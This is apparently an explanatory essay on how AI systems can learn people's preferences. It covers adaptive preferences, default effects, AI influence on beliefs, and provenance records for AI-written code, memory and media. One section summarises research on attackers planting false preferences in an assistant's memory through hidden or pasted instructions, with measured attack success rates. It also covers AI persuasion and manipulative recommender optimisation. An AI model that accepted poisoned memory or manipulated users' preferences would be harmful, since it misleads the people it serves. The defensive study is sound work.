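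The argument is most persuasive in the case of Alice's kitchen. She is the one who opens the cupboard every morning, and nobody gains if a robot honours the indifference she felt two years ago. A supporter could add that every taste comes from somewhere, such as a parent's kitchen or the only shop in the village. If outside influence disqualified a wish, few wishes would count. Breakey writes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few commentators are willing to say adapted preferences don't matter at all.

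### Wishes formed under narrow options deserve less weight

The classic challenge comes from Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes because he believes he cannot have them. If satisfying wants were all that mattered, keeping the grapes from him would then do him no harm. Elster argues that a preference formed this way can't justify the arrangement that produced it.

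Elster is concerned with how preferences form. As LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* points out, his account makes no reference to an objective idea of wellbeing. Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen also object to relying on adapted preferences, but on the basis of the capability approach, which judges how people are doing by what they are able to do and be.

Nussbaum's examples are much more serious than the choice of a mug. Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln in India, did not complain that women earned less than men for heavier work, because she accepted this as the way things were. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met women who had been severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they demanded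 clean water, electricity and a health visitor. A planner relying on their earlier contentment would have concluded that they needed none of these things.

Critics reply that this disrespects the people it is meant to help, and ask what entitles an outsider to tell women that their own wishes are mistaken. Nussbaum takes the charge seriously, and she also rejects the extreme view, which she calls "platonism", that what people want has no bearing on what is good for them. Part of her answer is to guarantee people options and leave them free not to use them. She also gives weight to what people think after a change, and the women in Andhra Pradesh would not have chosen to go back.

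Her argument is about basic political principles, the kind a constitution might protect, and she allows that preferences may be a good guide elsewhere. So it gives a robot little reason to second-guess Alice about a shelf. The argument would matter more if an assistant had spent two years showing Alice only jobs near her home and she now said she had no interest in travelling, because more is at stake and she has had little chance to find out what she was missing.

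### What matters is whether she would endorse how the wish was formed

People sometimes adjust their wants to their options on purpose, which Elster calls character planning. Someone who cannot afford to travel might set out to enjoy local walks. Elster considers this harmless or even good, although it resembles what the fox did. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) examines several ways to explain the difference between the two.

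The difference between them can't be consciousness alone, because people form most of their wants unconsciously, including the desire for food or sleep. More promisingly, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin holds that people are autonomous when they can reflect on their wants and accept or change them in light of their deeper values. But Colburn cites a counterexample by Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman brought up to obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes and wishes she had no such disobedient wants. On reflection, she would disown the one want that her upbringing did not instil.

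Colburn himself proposes that adapted preferences are a problem when they depend on covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains them. The fox would struggle to keep believing the grapes were sour if he admitted that he believed it only because they were out of reach. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adapted preferences are fully rational, and that the person's own appraisal separates the worthy ones from the rest.

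Alice's wish would probably pass the test. If somebody told her that the old robot picked the shelf arbitrarily, she would still reach to the right. A robot could therefore explain how the arrangement came about and ask whether she wants to keep it. The test is less reliable if the same influence also shaped the values she would use to judge it, as in Friedman's example.

### What staying with a default reveals

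Many people leave a machine's choice in place through inaction, not because they have adapted to it. Economists face the same problem with defaults, the options people get if they do nothing. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show what a researcher can still infer about preferences from such choices.

In their opening example, an internet company wants to use its customers' data. Suppose 40% agree when they have to opt in, and 65% go along with it when they have to opt out. Customers reveal what they prefer when they go against the default, as 40% do by agreeing under the first rule and 35% do by refusing under the second. If the two groups are alike, 75% would choose the same thing under either rule, and 53% of those (40 ÷ 75) prefer to share. The other 25% would follow whichever default they were given, so their choices do not reveal what they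 prefer.

Goldin and Reck applied this method to a large American company that changed its pension plan in April 1998. Under the old rule, new employees had to sign up, and 49.1% did. Under the new rule, the company enrolled them unless they opted out, and 85.9% ended up enrolled.

| What employees would do | Share of employees | What they prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Enrol under either rule | 49.1% | To enrol |
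| Stay out under either rule | 14.1% | To stay out |
| Follow the default | 36.8% | Their choices do not show |

About 63.2% of employees would make the same choice under either rule, and 77.7% of those, or 49.1% of all employees, prefer to enrol. Under the new rule 85.9% were enrolled, so only 57% of those enrolled would also have signed up for themselves. A system that treated every enrolment as a sign that the employee wanted to save would be relying on the company's choice for the other 43%.

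The default-followers may still have wanted to enrol. If they resembled colleagues of the same age, sex, race and income whose choice didn't depend on the default, about 71% of them would prefer to enrol. If they followed the default because the choice made little difference to them, the estimate is 56%. The data can't show which assumption is right.

Their method also assumes that someone who chooses the same thing under both defaults really prefers it. That assumption fails if the person makes the same mistake both times, such as putting off saving. Another assumption is that no one enrols only when they have to opt in. Without it, the figures show only that at least 77.7% of consistent employees prefer to enrol.

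When Alice moves a mug from where the robot put it, she is like an employee who opts out of a default. If she leaves the mug alone, she may be someone who would have put it there herself, or someone who would have left it wherever the robot put it. A manufacturer could find out how common each type of owner is by having its robots initially place the mug on the left for half its customers and on the right for the other half.

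The method would have to be used early, because Goldin and Reck also assume that the default does not change what people want. They think this holds for the pension plan, partly because employees whom the company had not enrolled automatically did not switch to the default contribution rate, as they might have if they had taken it as advice. The assumption is doubtful for people who have lived with a shelf for two years. If most of them had grown fond of whichever side they started with, the method would classify them as following the default and revealing no preference, even though they would have one by then.

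### When different standards recommend different actions

Carroll and colleagues built a formal model for cases where the default, or anything else an AI does, changes the person. An ordinary model has one reward function. Theirs has a family of them, written R_θ, where θ (theta) is the person's cognitive state, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences. An action a in state s can change both the world and the person:

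T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person changes to θ′. Two versions of the same person can score the same event differently, so the designer has to decide which versions' scores to count.

One of their examples is Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. A nudge energises her, and leaving her alone makes her tired again. When she is tired, she rates a nudge −100 and being left alone 10. When she is energised, she rates a nudge 100 and being left alone −100, even for times when she will be tired.

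Suppose the trainer makes five decisions, starting when Diana is tired. The totals follow from those scores.

| Whose scores count | Never nudge | Always nudge | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diana as she is at each moment | 50 | 300 | Nudge |
| Diana as she was at the start | 50 | −500 | Leave her alone |
| Diana as she is at the end of the plan | 50 | 500 | Nudge |

The first row represents the view that present wishes are what count. A recommender that learns from each click as it comes does roughly the same. Under this view, the better choice depends on how far ahead the trainer looks. Over two decisions, nudging scores 0 and leaving her alone scores 20, so the trainer should leave her alone. From three decisions onwards, nudging scores higher because the gains after she has changed outweigh the initial loss.

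Carroll and colleagues also propose a more cautious rule, under which the AI may act only if every version of the person would do at least as well as if the AI did nothing. Tired Diana would do worse if nudged, so the trainer must leave her alone.

Diana's case has exactly the same structure and numbers as that of Bob, the user whom a system turns into a conspiracy theorist, with exercise in place of conspiracy theories. The same standards therefore recommend the same actions for both. Yet readers may think a good trainer should give Diana a push, while many people would want the system to leave Bob alone. A formula that uses only the scores can't favour a nudge for Diana and oppose one for Bob, because the scores leave out the relevant difference, which is what the influence is and how it works.

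Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards and found problems with all of them. Some reward influence that people would object to, and others are so strict that doing nothing is often the only acceptable choice. Designing the system to plan less far ahead isn't a complete solution either. In another of their examples, clickbait is the best choice for a system that optimizes only for the next click, although it makes users lose trust in what they are shown.

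For a household robot, even "doing nothing" is hard to define. The robot has to put the mugs somewhere, and after two years people may be attached to whichever shelf it chose. The model also has no direct way to represent people's wishes about how their own wishes change, and the endorsement view depends on those wishes. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding a way to do this.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that it is unclear what matching a person's preferences means once those preferences change, and that an AI assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, as agreed by the people affected. This fits Diana and Bob better than any formula in the table, because such standards would let a trainer encourage a client but would not let an assistant recruit someone to a conspiracy theory. The difficulty is getting people to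 agree on the standards.

### How much does AI change people's minds?

Three experiments cited in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* show that AI can change what people believe in some settings. In a randomised experiment in 2023, Jakesch and colleagues found that writing with the help of an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. In 2024, Costello and colleagues found that short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. In 2025, Salvi and colleagues reported that GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic information about the person it was addressing. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may be more persuasive.

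Costello's result is the reverse of Bob's story. If we counted only people's initial beliefs, talking them out of a conspiracy theory would look like a failure, although most people would probably consider it an improvement. So evidence that an AI changed someone's mind does not establish that it did harm.

Influence is not always this strong, since the social media experiments on political attitudes had mixed results. Political opinions may be a poor guide to everyday tastes, though, because a person may resist an argument about taxes but get used to the products on a shelf without thinking about it. The simulations in which users' preferences drift towards a model's output do not measure how quickly tastes change, because the researchers chose the speed of the drift.

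The three persuasion experiments also differ from Alice's case because the AI in each one expressed a view or argued for one, whereas the robot just put the mugs away. The pension data are closer to her case, since the company changed what happened to people who did nothing, and this altered the outcome for more than a third of employees. But those data measure what employees did and do not show that anyone came to prefer saving because of the default.

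### The danger of holding people to their past

A system that discounted every adapted wish would make a different mistake, because it would most likely fall back on what the person wanted earlier. If Alice said she liked her mugs on the right, it would treat her earlier indifference as permission to move them. If she took up running because a friend's AI trainer had encouraged her, it might go on treating her as someone who hates exercise.

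Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, values at the start and then serves those values indefinitely. If Charlie begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them even when he would otherwise have come to question them. Judging by initial wishes can also make someone miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An assistant that served this ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

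*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* models a gentler form of the same pull. At each step, the assistant moves its estimate of the user's values a fraction λ (lambda) of the way towards their current values. The user relies on the assistant, so their values move a fraction α (alpha) of the way towards its estimate. The full model also includes the influence of friends, experience and chance.

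Suppose those other influences are absent, and Alice changes her mind about something while her assistant still has its old estimate of her view. Her view and the estimate then move towards each other, and she loses α ÷ (α + λ) of her change, where α is the rate at which the assistant pulls on her and λ is the rate at which it learns from her. If the rates are equal, she ends up halfway back to her old view. If the assistant learns nine times as fast as it pulls, she keeps 90% of the change.

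In this model, people use the assistant more when it agrees with them, which creates what the paper calls a trust trap. Alice and her assistant can agree closely while both are out of step with a world that has changed, and neither could tell this from their agreement. The model assumes that agreement increases use, and nobody has measured how strong this effect is in real users. But the model shows that an assistant can slow people's adaptation to change without any intention to influence them, if it is slow to update and widely trusted.

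The paper draws on two philosophers who argue against holding people to their current preferences. L. A. Paul holds that some experiences change people in ways they could not have foreseen, so a person tied to their current values might never have those experiences. Richard Pettigrew proposes that a rational choice should give some weight to a person's past, present and expected future values. His approach gives no single version of Alice a veto, but someone still has to set the weights.

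People also sometimes ask to be held to an earlier decision. Carroll and colleagues describe a user who tells an assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. The earlier instruction might be a considered plan that the user would still endorse, or one that no longer suits them. Such plans would be useless if the assistant always obeyed the latest request, but the user would lose the right to reconsider if it never did.

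### What a learner should record

A learner can act without settling this dispute, but it should record each preference together with the conditions under which it formed, because both sides would need that information. If it stores only "Alice prefers her mugs on the right", a later system can follow that preference but can't tell whether it reflects a taste, a habit or a lack of alternatives.

| What to record | Alice's mugs | How a later system could use it |
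|---|---|---|
| The present wish and how she expressed it | She objected when someone moved them | Leave them on the right |
| How the arrangement began | The first robot chose the shelf without instructions | Do not count the original choice as hers |
| The alternatives she has tried | None | Offer her a choice when she gets a new kitchen |
| Her view after hearing how it began | She wants to keep it | Give the wish more weight |
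| When she last expressed a view | This spring | Ask again if her circumstances change |

These entries matter more for some wishes than for others. Alice's present wish about the mugs is enough for the robot to act on, and questioning her about the history of her cupboard would annoy her. With the job listings, she has seen only nearby jobs, so the assistant should show her some others before it treats her lack of interest in travel as settled. If she still prefers to stay close to home after looking at them, that is better evidence of what she wants than her two years of seeing only nearby jobs without being asked.

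## Can records of who did what keep human and machine choices apart?

To record how Alice's wishes formed, a system must first distinguish the arrangements she made from those a machine made. The mugs don't show who arranged them, so the robot that moves them has to record it at the time. Provenance is a record of who or what produced something, when, and from which sources. Such records already exist for code, assistants' memories and media, although their designers mostly had other purposes, such as auditing and detecting fakes.

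### What the record has to hold

Four entries would let robot two interpret the eleven mugs that it finds on the right-hand shelf.

| Entry | First mug | Next ten mugs |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Alice | Robot one |
| On whose instruction | Her own | Alice said to put the mugs away but named no shelf |
| From what evidence | None needed | The position of the first mug |
| What Alice did about it | Chose the shelf | Did not object |

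With these entries, robot two can count the first mug as Alice's choice and the other ten as copies of it. It then correctly puts the odds that she prefers the right at 4 to 1, instead of 4.2 million to 1.

The evidence entry matters most when several machines have drawn on the same observation. Suppose Alice's shopping assistant also saw the first mug, through a camera, and noted that she likes the right-hand shelf. Without the entry, a newcomer might take the note and the robot's ten mugs for two independent pieces of evidence. The entry lets the newcomer trace both to the first mug and count it only once.

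To keep human and machine choices apart, records would need more than a list of everything a machine consulted. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what AI agents do, distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from events that merely influenced it. A false note in an assistant's memory can cause an action without supporting it. Similarly, ten mugs may influence where robot two puts the next one, but only Alice's mug supports the choice.

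The last entry needs several grades, because Alice's responses differ in how much they reveal. The probabilities below are invented.

| What Alice did about the robot's ten mugs | Chance if she prefers the right | Chance if she prefers the left | Odds for the right, including her first mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the robot to use the right-hand shelf | 80% | 20% | 16 to 1 |
| Said yes when it asked if the right was fine | 95% | 60% | 6.3 to 1 |
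| Noticed them and left them there | 99% | 90% | 4.4 to 1 |
| Never noticed them | 100% | 100% | 4 to 1 |

Each response counts once, no matter how many mugs the robot has shelved, because Alice made one decision about the whole shelf. Recording only "approved" in the first three cases would hide most of the difference between them.

### Who wrote this line?

The most direct attempt to label code by who wrote it is Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft format from the maker of an AI code editor. Every record has a version number, an ID, a time and a list of files. For each file, the record lists the conversations that contributed to it and the ranges of lines each conversation produced. It can mark the contributor as human, AI, mixed or unknown, and can name the AI model.

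1. It asks the version control system which revision last changed the line.
2. It opens the trace for that revision and file.
3. It finds the range that contains the line and reads the contributor.

Line numbers refer only to the recorded revision, so a range of lines can also include a hash. The hash is a short value computed from the text, and it helps a tool find the code after someone moves it.

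In Alice's task-tracking app, a trace might attribute lines 42 to 67 of the first file to a particular model. The trace would show a later agent that a machine had typed the numeric IDs in those lines, but not whose idea they were. If Alice had asked for numeric IDs, the lines would still be labeled "AI", and an agent that disregarded everything with that label would disregard her instruction.

Agent Trace has no field for instructions or approval, though a record can link to the conversation, which may contain both. Cursor says the format is not meant to track legal ownership or a model's training data, judge code quality, or require a particular interface. Developers decide where to store the records and how to preserve them when they merge or reorder changes.

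Adoption was still early in late 2026, and the specification remained a request for comments at version 0.1.0. In April, Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, had advised teams to assess it and named the coding tools Cline and OpenCode and the tracking tool Git AI among its early supporters. Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu* reports that the project also lists Cognition, which makes the agent Devin, and Google's Jules.

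This support has not produced a shared format, however. Git AI's *Track AI code from prompt to production* presents Git AI's own system as the open standard for this purpose. The system covers more than 14 agents and stores its labels in notes attached to each commit (a saved set of changes). A guide to the tool, *git ai*, describes a common format with Agent Trace as a later possibility. In October, Kainan and Hershman (2026) wrote in *Agentic process evidence* that no widely adopted standard yet existed for recording and governing what agents do.

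Other designs record more of the reasons behind code. *Tracybot* (Albu, Araújo Veras Rosa and colleagues, 2026) links each machine-written line to the request that produced it and to the earlier discussion, since the request may just be "go ahead". The tool can also export a decision record that lists the options the agent offered and the one the developer chose. If Alice's agent had offered numbers or text and she had picked numbers, a later agent could see that in the record.

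Kainan and Hershman propose a signed record of every session that affected a commit. The record must name an accountable owner, and it can also list the reviewers, the task and any guidelines the agent received. Software would block the release of any change whose record was missing or failed verification. They do not report any use of the system.

They also explain that a signature shows that a particular signer produced the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record is true or complete. The same limit applies to TRACE, a separate standard with a similar name. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) reports that TRACE uses the computer's hardware security features to certify which software, policies and tools an agent ran with. A certified record of robot one's software would prove that the robot shelved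 ten mugs, but it wouldn't show what Alice thought of them.

### Who said this?

An assistant's memory needs similar labels, because an unlabeled note that "Alice prefers author-narrated audiobooks" may come from her request, the assistant's guess or a suggestion she ignored. Typed memory stores each of these as a different kind of entry.

In *Eywa*, Joshi (2026) separates evidence, signals and beliefs. Evidence is the original material, including what the user said and what the assistant proposed, labeled with the speaker and time. Signals are features that software detects in the evidence, such as dates, decisions, approvals and rejections. Beliefs are a model's conclusions, each of which must cite its evidence. In the audiobook case, such a memory would hold a proposal from the assistant but no approval from the user, so a model in a later session could detect that the preference had no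 support. Joshi notes that a citation shows where a claim came from, not whether it is true. For example, an accurate record of a sarcastic remark can still mislead.

The links also have to survive updates. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), which presents a competing product, reports that Mem0 loses the source when it updates a fact, Memobase deletes its sources, and Mastra keeps none after it condenses its log. It also reports that Supermemory and Hindsight retain a link. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents' memories, takes a stricter approach. Each memory must point to at least one original item, such as a command's output or a person's feedback, and include a reason for its existence. If a memory has too little support, the system can hold it back for review. The benchmark could not show whether this prevents harm, because the rate of harmful memories was zero under every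 condition it tested.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of a benefit in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*. Their system, MEMIR, stores verbatim passages, search cues and factual claims separately. Only claims can serve as facts, and every claim must be supported by at least one passage. They tested MEMIR on 400 questions about 20 very long conversations, with another AI model grading the answers.

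| Type of question | Best earlier system | MEMIR |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten types | 40.7 | 48.3 |
| Recognising that the answer is not in memory | 25.0 | 37.5 |
| Resolving contradictions | 20.6 | 32.3 |
| Following the user's preferences | 68.1 | 71.4 |

The largest gains are in tasks that require working out what the stored evidence supports. But the samples are small. If the questions divide evenly among the ten types, the improvement from 25.0 to 37.5 amounts to five questions. On a second benchmark, MEMIR scored highest on three of four question types, but on questions that combine several facts it scored 70.2, below the best earlier system's 74.8.

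These tests measure whether an assistant remembers correctly, which is not quite the same as whether it credits the right person. MEMIR requires a passage to support every claim, but the passage may be something the assistant said. Chen and colleagues added a ledger to their agents' memories that is closer to what Alice needs, since it records who proposed an arrangement and how the user replied. Wang and colleagues found that no benchmark in their catalogue tests the whole chain from original evidence to final action.

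### Labels on pictures, sound and text

Media files can carry signed metadata about their origin and edits. Under the C2PA standard, which many camera and software makers support, a program lists what it did to a picture, adds a hash of the picture and signs the result with a private key. Anyone can then check the signature, and if the picture is changed later, it no longer matches the hash. But a screenshot contains none of this information, and many websites discard it when someone uploads a file.

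A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the content. An image generator can alter pixels in a pattern too faint to see, which a detector can often still find after cropping or compression. A text generator can favour words from a secret half of its vocabulary. Ordinary writing would take about 100 of every 200 words from that half, give or take 7, so a count of 140 would be strong evidence of the watermark. A watermark needs many small choices to hide the pattern in. Putting a mug on one of two shelves is a single choice, as is storing an ID as a number, so neither can hold a watermark.

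Several governments have made labels of this kind compulsory:

- **European Union.** The AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic images, sound, video and text in a form that machines can read. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date, and the European Commission later proposed extra time for systems already on the market.
- **China.** Rules in force since September 2025 require visible labels on several types of AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's metadata.
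- **California.** The AI Transparency Act requires large providers to put hidden disclosures in generated images, video and sound, but not text. Legislators moved its start date from January to August 2026.

These duties apply to content. They would help a system that learns Alice's taste from her photo library set aside the generated pictures. But none of them requires a robot to label a cupboard it has arranged, a thermostat to explain its schedule, or an office assistant to mark the order of steps in a workflow as its own choice.

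### When two authors share a line

Even with a good format, it is hard to separate human and machine choices when a person edits a machine's work. Agent Trace's label for this is "mixed", which applies whether the developer corrected one word or rewrote nearly everything.

Albu and colleagues' tool instead measures how similar the old and new versions of a block are. If the score is above 0.75, the block keeps its label, so code the agent wrote still counts as the agent's. This is meant to stop trivial edits, such as formatting or renaming, from relabelling machine-written code as human. But renaming can express a preference, which the learner needs to know about even when little text has changed. Field naming was one of the six conventions that Zhu and colleagues tested, and if Alice takes the trouble to rename a field, the new name may be the only part of the block that reflects her wishes.

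In a survey of 24 people, most of them early in their careers, more than 83% agreed with the tool's labels in four of five scenarios. They judged screenshots and had not used the tool. Participants found the labels "human" and "agent" too simple for code that a developer had modified, and asked for layers of authorship. For Alice's app, layers could attribute the block to the agent and the name to her.

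### When approval means very little

Records can also make weak approval look strong. Albu and colleagues' tool marks a decision as "accepted" once the developer commits the code, whether or not the developer considered the alternatives. Kainan and Hershman's format lists human reviewers but doesn't require an entry for what they examined. In their example, the owner and the reviewer are the same person. As with the reviewer who approves dozens of small choices in one click, the safest reading of these approvals is that nothing seemed bad enough to stop the change.

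A more useful entry would show which options the person saw and which one they picked. Nobody could record this for every line, but an agent could do so for the few choices likely to spread, such as an ID format.

Written instructions are not always a person's words either. Coding tools can draft a project's instruction file themselves after examining the code. Because coding agents follow written rules very reliably, a rule in that file still looks like the clearest possible statement of what the team wants. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) examined the instruction files of thousands of projects and found the standard opening line or headings that such a tool produces in 15.8% of the projects. Among projects whose files had a usable history, 17.7% had an instruction file first added in a commit marked as AI-made. These traces do not establish who wrote the files,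 and a person may have checked every line. Still, if an agent turns numeric IDs from a habit in Alice's code into a rule in her instruction file, the next agent will treat that habit as an order.

### When labels disappear

Labels get lost when people copy, merge or reorganise files. Git AI's *Changelog* reports that teams lost labels or found them on the wrong code after combining commits or merging copies of a project. Updates to three coding tools changed the format of their messages, and each change left AI edits untracked without any warning. Another bug marked lines between an agent's edits as human. Git AI has fixed these faults, but new ones will probably keep appearing because its format depends on many other companies' products.

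The damage depends on how a system interprets a missing label. Albu and colleagues' tool attributes every unlabelled line to a human, even though it tracks only the agents it supports. This becomes riskier as machines write more of the code. Suppose machines wrote 75 of every 100 lines and labels cover 95% of those. That leaves 25 human lines and about 4 machine lines unlabelled, so machines wrote about 13% of the unlabelled lines. The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

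| Machine-written share of all code | Unlabelled lines from machines if labels cover 95% of machine-written code | If labels cover 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 17% |
| 75% | 13% | 38% |
| 90% | 31% | 64% |

In the bottom-right case, most of the code that appears to be human-written is not. Agent Trace's "unknown" label avoids this mistake if tools use it whenever a record is missing.

### When the user pastes it in

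A label that correctly records which channel a text came through can still name the wrong author. If Alice copies a paragraph from a website into her assistant's chat window, the assistant correctly records that it came from her account, but someone else wrote it. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, study this problem in the case of attackers who want to plant false preferences in an assistant's memory.

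In one example, an assistant has recorded that a user likes detailed technical explanations. In week six, it receives a request for short summaries with no code. The same words could come from a user who has changed jobs, wants brevity only in certain meetings, or is joking about a long answer, or they could come from an attack hidden in a document.

A simple rule might look only at recency (how long ago the old preference last received support) and source (the channel through which the new claim arrived). Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on how well any such rule can do:

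false claims accepted + genuine changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ

Both terms on the left are rates between 0 and 1. The number δ (delta) measures how much false claims and genuine changes differ in the information the rule uses, when the attacker imitates genuine changes as closely as possible. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

If a rule accepts a fraction P of genuine changes and a fraction Q of false claims, its two error rates add up to Q + (1 − P), or 1 − (P − Q). The largest possible value of P − Q is δ.

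Suppose 80% of genuine changes arrive in the user's own messages and 20% in documents, while an attacker's closest possible imitation is split evenly between the two. Then δ is 0.3. A rule that trusts only the user's messages accepts 50% of the false claims and rejects 20% of the genuine changes, for a total of 0.7, which is the limit. If the attacker could match the 80–20 split, the total could not fall below 1, and accepting claims at random would do as well as any other rule.

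CAPTURE also uses the conversation history. For each new claim, it can keep the old belief, add a new one, narrow the old one to a particular setting, revise it, hold the claim back until something else supports it, or ask the user. It stores lasting, situational and passing preferences separately, so a remark about one meeting does not overwrite a long-standing preference.

Hossain and colleagues tested it on 480 simulated conversations with 96 simulated users. The win rate is how often an AI judge preferred the system's answers to those of an assistant without personalisation.

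| Method | Win rate | Attacks that succeeded | Genuine changes followed | Jokes, typos and weak hints wrongly adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour recent statements | 63.8% | 51.6% | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| Replace old claims with new ones | 66.1% | 34.8% | 81.5% | 24.1% |
| Trust only the user's channel | 61.5% | 20.0% | 74.1% | 19.6% |
| Simpler model with the same training labels | 69.3% | 15.9% | 82.1% | 12.4% |
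| CAPTURE | 71.5% | 11.5% | 83.5% | 8.9% |
| Perfect knowledge of the user's state | 82.4% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The rule of trusting only the user's channel worked best against instructions hidden in documents, letting through 4.8% of attacks, compared with 7.0% for CAPTURE. But when the user had pasted in the attacker's text, the rule let through 43.6% of attacks and CAPTURE let through 17.5%. The simpler model did nearly as well as CAPTURE overall, so most of the improvement came from training on labelled examples rather than from CAPTURE's design.

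CAPTURE's advantage also shrank against an attacker who had a copy of it and searched for wording that would fool it. Its failure rate rose to 24.7%, compared with 22.1% for the rule that trusted only the user's channel, but this difference was too small to be reliable. CAPTURE still followed more of the genuine changes than that rule did.

### What a question adds

The limit applies to rules for interpreting existing information, but asking a question brings in new information. Hossain and colleagues show that asking is worthwhile when the burden of asking plus the chance of a wrong answer is below the chance of error without asking. If Alice would misunderstand the question 5% of the time, and interrupting her is as bad as a 3% chance of a mistake, a robot should ask whenever its best guess has more than an 8% chance of being wrong.

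With the full record of the eleven mugs, a robot would see that it had a one in five chance of being wrong, and would ask. Robot two wouldn't ask, because it is wrongly confident. The record therefore helps even when it can't settle what Alice wants, because it makes the robot uncertain enough to ask.

In the simulations, CAPTURE asked a question in 7.8% of interactions. When it could not ask, the share of genuine changes it followed fell by 3.6 percentage points. Hossain and colleagues also replayed the histories of 40 real people, and CAPTURE kept most of its lead over the method that replaces old claims with new ones. But when it asked a question in these replays, it received the person's stored label, which always counted as correct. Asking would help less if a busy person said yes just to end the conversation.

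### Honest predecessors

Robot one was not trying to deceive anyone, so the worst-case limit does not apply to it directly, but the reasoning behind the limit still holds. Whatever produces the false evidence, the two error rates add up to at least 1 minus the difference between its traces and a person's. A helpful robot makes that difference small simply by copying Alice's habits, and a mug it has shelved looks exactly like one she shelved herself.

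But an honest predecessor can label its own work, which an attacker would avoid doing. Reliable labels would make the two kinds of mug easy to tell apart, so records should work better against honest mistakes than against attacks. The attack rates in the table don't measure how often an ordinary assistant misreads its predecessor. The figures for jokes, typos and weak hints are more relevant, because nobody in those cases meant any harm. Even trusting only the user's channel led to the wrong conclusion in 19.6% of those cases.

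Hossain and colleagues also ran CAPTURE on a separate benchmark with no attackers, where it could not ask questions. It revised beliefs about as accurately as the method that favours recent statements (0.78 compared with 0.79) but resolved contradictions more accurately (0.72 compared with 0.58). Paying attention to history therefore seems useful even when everyone is honest.

CAPTURE holds a doubtful claim until something corroborates it. That practice would have to change to work in Alice's kitchen, because robot one's ten mugs would appear to corroborate the first one, and a shopping assistant's note would appear to corroborate them all. The new robot would have to trace each item back to its original evidence and release the claim only if it found new evidence from Alice.

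## What can a learner do when the records are missing?

Robot two finds eleven mugs on Alice's right-hand shelf and no record of who put them there. It can look for signs that a machine did, allow for that possibility in its calculations, or get new evidence from Alice. Looking for signs works well for long texts, inconsistently for code, and badly for the placement of mugs.

### Traces that coding agents leave

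Coding agents often leave signs of their work. Claude Code, for example, normally adds a line naming Claude as a co-author to each commit. Others leave a settings file in the project or give their branches recognisable names. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, compiled 196 such signs for 63 agents and searched 128,018 active GitHub projects for them in February 2026.

Robbes and colleagues found agents' files, or an instruction to keep such files out of the shared code, in 12.1% of the projects. Another 12,951 projects had no such files but had commits or pull requests that bore an agent's mark, which raised the share with signs of agent use to 22.2%. Among the projects with files, 61% also had marked commits. If agents leave marks equally often in projects where they are used but leave no files, the true share is about 28.7%, though Robbes and colleagues call this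 a very rough approximation.

The signs are reliable when they are present. Two researchers checked about 400 each of the flagged files, commits and pull requests, and found clear mistakes in at most 2% of each group. A missing sign is much weaker evidence. Claude Code has a setting that stops it from signing commits, and the study then counts those commits as human. Some developers let an agent write the code but commit it themselves, and one set up an automatic process to remove the labels that the agent Codex adds. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that merging several commits into one can also erase the signatures.

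How much a search misses depends on what it looks for. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million code repositories. In data to late 2025, they found 28,154 commits by looking up Claude Code's own account, which was only 3.3% of the 850,157 they found once they also searched for signatures in commit messages. A separate census of pull requests missed 79% of the projects in which commits revealed Claude Code, while a census of commits missed nearly every project that used Codex. A later agent that finds an agent's signature on the first task file in Alice's app can be fairly sure that a machine helped to write it, but it learns very little if the file is unsigned.

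### Detecting AI-written text

Without a signature, a learner can examine the work itself. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, tested this on 36,427 documents. The commercial detector Pangram 4.1 and the general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the entirely AI-written texts. Of 9,687 human-written English texts, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini flagged one.

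Who decided what to say matters more for inferring preferences than who chose the words. If Alice gives an assistant three points and it writes the email, the points are still hers. Desai and colleagues also tested this distinction, using stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as AI-made in 98% of cases, but Gemini 4 Argon in only 30%.

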